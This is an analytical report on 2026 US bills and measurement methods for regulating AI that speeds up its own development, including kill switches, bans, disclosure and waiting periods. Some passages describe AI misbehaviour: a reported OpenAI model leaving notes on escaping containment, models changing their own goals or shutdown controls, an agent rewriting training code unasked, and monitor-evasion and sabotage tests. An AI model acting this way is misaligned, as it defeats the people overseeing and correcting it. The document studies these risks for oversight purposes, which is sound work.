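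### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order developers to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

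TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes two grounds for an emergency shutdown order: a loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill also requires companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

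The bill does not make research automation a ground for a shutdown, and it might not cover models used only for internal research. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and that shutdown orders apply to deployed models. A model used only for internal research earns nothing directly. The company might be covered because of another model that it sells, but that would be an odd way to regulate the internal one.

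Shutting down a model that has already been training others stops it from doing more, but its successors remain, along with whatever it did to them.

### Two proposals for a ban

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, wants to prohibit AI self-improvement until the government is ready for it. He gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* on 29 September 2026. At that point he had not yet introduced the bill, but planned to.

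The bill would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve" or that change their basic goals, containment controls or shutdown controls "on their own". Companies could not work on such models until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the work. The agency would also license the training and release of frontier models and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

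The ban's scope depends on what "recursively self-improve" means, and Khanna's explanation is narrow. In a television interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he described it as AI that people no longer train because it "can train itself", and said this was not yet possible. On that description, the ban would prevent a future step rather than anything companies did in 2026, and someone would have to decide when a company had taken that step. If engineers still approve the training runs but AI does everything else, it is debatable whether people are training the model.

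The remaining bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is the strictest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September. MeriTalk (2026) gives that as the date of introduction, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed the bill as planned in mid-September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, dates its unveiling to 23 September.

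Legislation introduced by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke either the ban or the pause could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

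The release and the bill's summary define superintelligence differently. The release defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary, as MeriTalk reports it, also includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that the best models of 2026 already meet this much wider definition.

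Casar said the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This phrase describes full research automation better than anything in the other bills. But it is a sponsor's description, and the examples the release lists of capabilities to be removed are resisting shutdown and unauthorised cyberattacks.

| Bill | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
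|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed events and capabilities, including unprompted research automation | Report within 7 days | Commerce Department | $2 million a day | Introduced 25 June, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties by company size | Reports, audits, outside assessment, obeying suspension orders | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an order | Introduced 23 July, not passed |
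| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Keep a shutdown ability and use it when ordered | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day | Introduced 23 July, not passed |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own goals or controls | Stop until a new agency approves | New federal agency | Criminal penalties | Announced 28 September, not passed |
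| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development generally | Never build the first, pause the second | New cabinet department | Dissolution of the company and 20 years in prison | Introduced in September, not passed |

Other proposals were less related to self-improving AI or less developed. WLRN mentions a planned bill on guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, and a Senate draft that would reportedly make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

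The bills all had poor prospects. Common Dreams quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, as hoping in late September that any guardrails would be "voluntary", and Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

### An engineer with a coding assistant

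An ordinary case makes the definitions easier to compare. An engineer at a large AI company asks a coding assistant to speed up the program that trains the company's next model. The assistant rewrites one part, the engineer checks and accepts the change, and training runs 10% faster. This is AI research automation. Because the next model will be a better coding assistant, it is also, in a modest way, one cycle of recursive self-improvement.

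The state laws require nothing specific in this case. The company should already have a framework that covers internal use, and a faster program does not change its duties. The FRONTIER Act would treat it the same way, and nothing has happened that could justify a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to covering this case, since cutting the cost of a large training run by 10% is arguably a material acceleration. But the engineer prompted the assistant, and the company is unlikely to think that one such change has serious implications for national security.

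It is unclear whether Khanna's proposal would apply here. By the explanation Khanna gave in the interview, it would not, because a person is still training the model. The summary is less clear. It prohibits models that change their objectives or controls "on their own", but it may not limit the ban on recursive self-improvement in the same way. If it doesn't, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers this case because the assistant has helped to build a better version of itself. A workable bill would need to state how much human involvement exempts a project.

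The Sanders and Casar bill would probably stop the engineer. If training the company's next model counts as advanced AI development, the pause prohibits it whether the engineer uses the assistant or writes every line by hand. Casar's phrase about AI developing new AI "instead of humans" would not cover this case, because the engineer is still involved.

In a variation on this case, the company tells an agent to reduce the company's computing costs, and the agent finds and rewrites the training program, which no one had mentioned.

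| | Engineer asks for the change | Agent makes it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No specific duty | Report only if the agent deceived the company and showed materially higher catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not covered | Report if "unprompted" includes acting on a general goal, and the company sees serious implications |
| FRONTIER Act | No specific duty | Report only if it amounts to loss of control or dangerous deception |
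| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Shutdown possible only if it amounts to a loss-of-control event |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Unclear | More likely banned |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably stopped by the general pause | Probably stopped by the general pause |

Most of these laws and bills are triggered by how independently an AI agent acts rather than by how much research AI does. A company whose engineers make ten thousand requests like the first one has automated much more of its work than a company with one wayward agent, but the second company is more likely to have to file a report. This is sensible if the main fear is loss of control, but it would miss an acceleration that happened entirely under supervision.

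### Could federal law override the states?

The US Constitution lets Congress override state laws, a power called pre-emption, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. According to the National Law Review, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reported that it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) concluded that the wording could apply to three state laws on frontier developers. *Congress unveils 269-page Great American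 AI Act* (Your AI Reference, 2026) names the states as California, New York and Illinois and says that Trahan's office described their laws as being "federalized". The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute and $100 million a year for three years.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers fewer subjects but has no three-year limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

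It is unclear whether this would displace SB 53. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". Developers would answer that the bill also forbids states to *enforce* such laws, which makes little sense unless it covers some that already exist. If the developers are right, there could be some months when neither state nor federal duties apply, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting.

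After that, companies would face stricter rules than California's on most points. They would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition of an incident would be broader. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties. California's whistleblower section would probably survive, since it is not among the three subjects.

The FRONTIER Act would weaken oversight of self-improving AI mainly by limiting what states could do next. New York's office could no longer assess catastrophic risk by requiring developers to report how much of their research they had automated, and California could not add such a requirement to SB 53. The act does not include one either. The Commerce Department might be able to get the information through its rules for outside assessors, but the bill does not direct it to.

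As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January.

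## Can a regulator tell when AI is speeding up its own development?

A rule that takes effect when AI speeds up AI research needs a measurable trigger. Many of the laws and bills so far use training compute, which is a poor choice because it tracks the size of a training run, not whether people or AI did the research behind it. Researchers and companies have proposed other measures. Scores on research tasks and the length of task a model can finish show what AI could do in a laboratory, while the share of work that AI does and the compute spent on experiments it designs show what it is doing there. The pace at which models improve is the only measure that shows whether progress is getting faster, but it doesn't show the cause.

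### What models are able to do

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are the easiest measure to get because companies already publish the results. Toner and colleagues rank the skills of AI research from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and directing a research programme. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for the first two skills but none for the last two. AI research cannot be fully automated without all four, so an official who watched only benchmarks might see little sign of full automation until shortly before it happened. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to advance from one skill to the next.

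Anthropic's own experiments provide some evidence about the upper rungs. One compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fist and colleagues report that in another experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%, with five to seven days each. The results are striking, but a regulator could not rely on experiments that a company designs and chooses to publish.

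*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with benchmarks. Test questions leak into training data, and models soon score so well that a test can no longer distinguish between them. Most benchmarks test AI working alone, whereas companies mostly pair it with people. Rising scores can therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

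METR measures the length of task a model can complete, which it calls the model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter figure. The measure has no maximum, so it does not top out as quickly as a percentage score does.

Published growth rates for time horizons differ a lot. Fist and colleagues cite METR's January 2026 update for a doubling about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same update, puts recent growth at about tenfold per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The gap comes mostly from the choice of years, since growth before 2024 was only about threefold per year. A rule that referred to "the historical trend" in time horizons would have to specify which trend.

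AI's performance on very long tasks is also hard to measure. Toner and colleagues expect that highly automated research would require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. Paying experts to spend months on test tasks is slow and expensive, and by the time the tester has a human baseline, the models it was meant to test may be out of date.

### What AI does inside a company

A company can count how much of its code AI writes. Anthropic put Claude's share at 80% in June 2026, according to The Next Web, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a figure of 50% of new code at Google. But AI's share of the code can rise much more than productivity does. If an engineer writes the same 100 lines as before and has AI add 900 lines of largely unneeded tests, AI has written 90% of the code, but the engineer has got little more done. For this reason, a post on the blog of Redwood Research,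 an AI safety group, guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity.

Anthropic attempted a better measure when it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains the purpose of the estimate, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated each kind's level of automation.

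The levels come from the research group Epoch AI and run from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
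|---|---|
| 5, fully autonomous | None |
| 4, AI leads | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| 3, AI collaborates | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Less than 10% |

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how abruptly the work itself changed. A task enters the 26% when AI goes from doing large chunks of it to doing most of it, so a modest improvement across many similar tasks can add a lot of work to the total at once. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such estimates and that AI is rating the work of AI. If the Claude model that studied the tasks overrated AI's part in them, the Claude model that did the rating might well make the same mistake. The figure is still the most informative of its kind, and repeating the same method every few months would show a trend even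 if the level were somewhat wrong.

Compute use is harder to misjudge, because companies keep logs of what their chips do. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute used for those designed mainly by people. Because chips are scarce, the ratio would show how far a company's leaders trust AI to judge which experiments are worth running. Someone would still have to decide how to classify an experiment that an engineer outlined and an AI agent reworked.

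Anthropic has published a similar ratio. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research. To calculate the second figure, the company must already identify which compute goes to AI-driven research, so it could presumably publish that total with little extra effort.

### Has progress sped up?

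Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the change occurring in April 2024. Epoch linked this to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The speed-up was not a sign of automated research. According to Fist and colleagues, Epoch's benchmarking showed no further recent speed-up as of August 2026.

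That finding is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, which measures a share of the work, not the rate of progress. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, research would run only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still do the rest at their old speed. Tasks on which AI collaborates with people could add to this gain, while the time people spend supervising AI would reduce it. Either way, the gain might be too small to distinguish from noise. Epoch's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, was 154 points, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

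Any speed-up would also appear first in models that Anthropic had not released, which Epoch could not test. In February 2026 Claude led almost none of the company's research, so much of the design of a model on sale by August came from earlier, less automated work.

METR had information about unreleased models at one company, Anthropic. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They had benchmark scores for the unreleased models, data on training and compute, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

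The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. This supports the idea that outsiders who test only public models will notice a speed-up late.

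METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. There were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Staff surveys gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly in informal Slack polls, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

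There is no agreed way to convert gains in individual productivity into gains in overall AI progress. Anthropic had earlier implied that individual productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. A true 12-fold gain in individual productivity would therefore mean far less than a doubling of progress on Anthropic's conversion and more than a doubling on Redwood's, so a regulator who collected only staff surveys could not tell whether progress had doubled.

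METR's study is the best evidence so far that AI research automation has sped up progress at a leading company, but it has limits. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI improves fastest. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. And one company's record does not show that the whole industry has accelerated.

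### The thresholds companies set themselves

Several leading companies have written thresholds for research automation into their voluntary safety policies. They revise these policies often, so the table gives dated versions, which may not be the ones in force in December 2026.

| Policy | Threshold for research automation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | AI can replace an entry-level remote researcher, or two years of average 2018–2024 progress happen in one |
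| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI makes progress substantially faster than historical rates, or can replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost |
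| Meta, February 2025 | None; the policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these thresholds concern what AI can do, and others concern the pace of progress. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes both. Its pace test would confirm a danger only after the fact. The policy gives four weeks per generation as an example, and if that pace had to last three months, the company would have built about three generations before meeting the test.

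Thresholds based on pace also depend on the period used as a baseline. Anthropic's 2024 wording refers to 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. A company that chose an unusually fast period as its baseline could delay reaching the threshold for a long time.

It also matters whether a threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Progress would then nearly reach a limit of "twice the former pace" but remain some way short of "twice as fast because of AI".

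Anthropic's public position in August 2026 was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) attributes this estimate to the company's risk report. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

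In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was Cotra's reading of the policy and METR's findings, not an announcement by Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to the study on 5 November by promising a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

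In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey and wrote that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR described such acceleration at Anthropic, where AI was mostly assisting people and progress was already about twice as fast.

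### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not depend on knowing how much research AI has done. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text. Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough.

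If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A perfect predictor would score 0. The right-hand column below converts OpenAI's scores into the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
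|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Differences in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, look tiny next to the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to emerge as prediction improves, although nobody knew in advance which would appear at which score. He also expects that AI could discover many better methods for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, in quick succession as soon as 2027. Those gains would show up in perplexity whether people or AI had found the methods.

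A perplexity limit would also catch the efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but it wouldn't show what caused a speed-up. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits that change over time, with perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no value or date for the first limit.

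Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low a score can go. As models approach that floor, a small improvement in perplexity may bring a large jump in ability, so a limit would need to be very precise in the range where precision is hardest. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them.

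Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December that perplexity misses capabilities and that companies can game it. OpenAI's figures support the first objection. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, even though almost three years separate them. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason through problems step by step, which made them far more capable without improving their perplexity.

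A limit based only on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, would also be easy to get around. A company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on graded attempts at tasks. The model would stay within the limit while getting better at everything the limit was meant to control, including AI research. The company could also make the model's score look worse by choosing test text that it predicts badly. A shared, secret test set would prevent that, but not the switch to reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still be a useful addition to a regulator's other figures.

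### What outsiders cannot see

Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that public knowledge of research automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They thought research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started to operate outside the companies. Later in the year Anthropic and OpenAI published much more, but they still chose what to publish and when.

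METR's study shows the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions depended on what was removed. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

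Fist and colleagues think such concerns are manageable. They argue that the leading companies in the United States and China probably all know the general technical measurements already, and that the public interest in what each company is automating outweighs commercial secrecy. They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, which covers most of McCandlish's objection, so the two positions are closer than they look. A figure such as 26% helps a rival very little, but an account of which training methods AI improved could help a lot.

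The disclosures they recommend include:

- how often people review or correct AI's work on each type of task;
- how compute divides between training, experiments and serving customers;
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones;
- how staff numbers and the use of AI in research are changing;
- how much each source of progress, such as better data or better algorithms, contributes.

Toner and colleagues want much of the same information, but would also ask whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do. They warn that a staffing figure may lag, because a company can sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it hires.

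Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Their candidates are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than people. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide acceleration at a single company. A regulator looking for the start of a feedback loop would need figures for each company.

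Other figures would show whether human oversight is keeping up. Anthropic reported that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions its agents made in August 2026, or over 20,000 in total. A low rate can mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. To tell which, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's monitoring catches it. They also propose that companies keep a list of what AI may do without human approval, which an inspector could read in an afternoon.

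### How often would a regulator have to look?

If progress runs at three times its former pace, the upper end of METR's range, a report updated every six months, as under the EU code, covers what used to be 18 months of change. At twice the former pace, it covers 12 months. A company moving three times as fast would have to file every two months to limit each report to six months of change at the old pace.

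A single report cannot show that the pace of AI development has changed, and one surprising figure may be noise. If reports come every six months and an official waits for a second one to confirm the first, a full year passes. If development had tripled in pace, that year would bring as much progress as three years did before. Monthly reports would cut the wait to two months, or six months of progress at the earlier pace.

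Monthly capability scores may be feasible for some companies, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An estimate like the 26% would be harder to repeat every month if people had to check AI ratings of thousands of tasks. Compute logs and lists of permissions already exist or are easy to keep, so a regulator could ask for those monthly and request the full assessment only when compute use or permissions change sharply.

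## Should governments restrict self-improvement, monitor it or leave it alone?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow development down but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

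Fist and colleagues reconstruct three claims behind the letter: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, that this automation would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. The letter gives no specific reasons for any of them.

On timing, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to 2028 or earlier, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Some of these dates come from companies that are trying to meet them. But even 2032 is soon for lawmakers, since the EU AI Act took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

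### Would full automation be dangerous?

Fist and colleagues concede that the claim about danger rests more on qualitative argument than on data. A delay would help most with dangerous capabilities that arrive before defences against them, because it would give defenders time. It would help less with weakened oversight, because oversight also requires somebody to read the research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies heavily on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He admits nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

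That forecast is one person's judgement, and the incident supports only part of it. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the incident does not show that automated research was to blame. It is still relevant because, if models improve faster, a company has less time to fix one failure before it has a more capable model to contain.

Fist and colleagues mention more direct evidence, a report that an OpenAI model left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment. It is still unclear where the notes were and what they contained, and leaving notes is very different from corrupting a successor's training.

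Automation also helps defenders. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring enormous benefits to science and health care, and possibly a higher risk of losing control.

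Full automation might not speed up progress much. Fist and colleagues note that data could run short, or that skill at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. The oversight problem is the firmest part of the claim because it does not depend on speed. That problem is enough to justify preparation, though the evidence does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

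### Would the ability to slow down help?

Extra time helps only if people can use it. Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

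Fist and colleagues also argue that if something goes badly wrong and no careful method of slowing down exists, the public may demand a crude one, such as Sanders's proposed ban on new AI data centres. Such a ban would slow research, but it would also stop hospitals and businesses from getting more use out of existing AI.

The main worry about building such an ability is that someone may misuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave and none to making officials behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is a fair objection to giving a regulator the power to halt AI development, but it is much weaker against research into ways of checking what a data centre is doing, because that research commits nobody to a slowdown. The letter's claim is therefore easier to defend as its signatories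 worded it than as a call to slow down now.

### A ban, or limits now

Khanna wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement until the government has safeguards, and Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough (Common Dreams, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a UK bill also sought to ban superintelligent AI.

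The Future of Life Institute wants limits on self-improvement itself as well as on its results. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), calls on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and to keep the limits until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also says governments must not offer companies protection from liability in return for accepting inspectors.

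Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, provide perhaps the best argument for a ban, although they made it while criticising Amodei's plan. They argue that regulators can't approve models case by case because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later. A regulator's approval would then mean very little, but companies could still advertise it. A ban would avoid this problem because it does not depend on reliable safety tests.

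A ban on superintelligence depends on a definition, and the sponsors' definitions are loose. It is also awkward to apply in advance, since a company learns what a model can do only by training it. Nobody has said what finding would show that self-improvement had been made safe, so Brakel's temporary limits could become permanent by default.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his dispute with Sanders is mostly about enforcement; otherwise, it is about how dangerous AI is. thezvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he thinks companies can build AI safely.

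### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
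- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Beyond certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. It has also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

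A waiting period limits how often the self-improvement loop can repeat. If a model can't help build its successor until 90 days after its own training, the loop can complete only about four cycles a year, however good AI becomes at research. Amodei compares this to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

It would slow progress less between now and then. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, and finds 14 days absurdly short. The table applies the same assumption to the longer waits. Its last column assumes that research would continue with the previous model at half the speed.

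| Wait after each model | Most cycles per year | Total waiting over six generations | Actual delay if the older model works half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days | 270 days |

The proposed law might gain six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Yoon is right, because four cycles a year could be very fast if each brought a large improvement.

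The phrase "significantly more capable" is another weak point, because a series of slightly better models might never trigger the wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, much as the EU code appears to do for outside testing.

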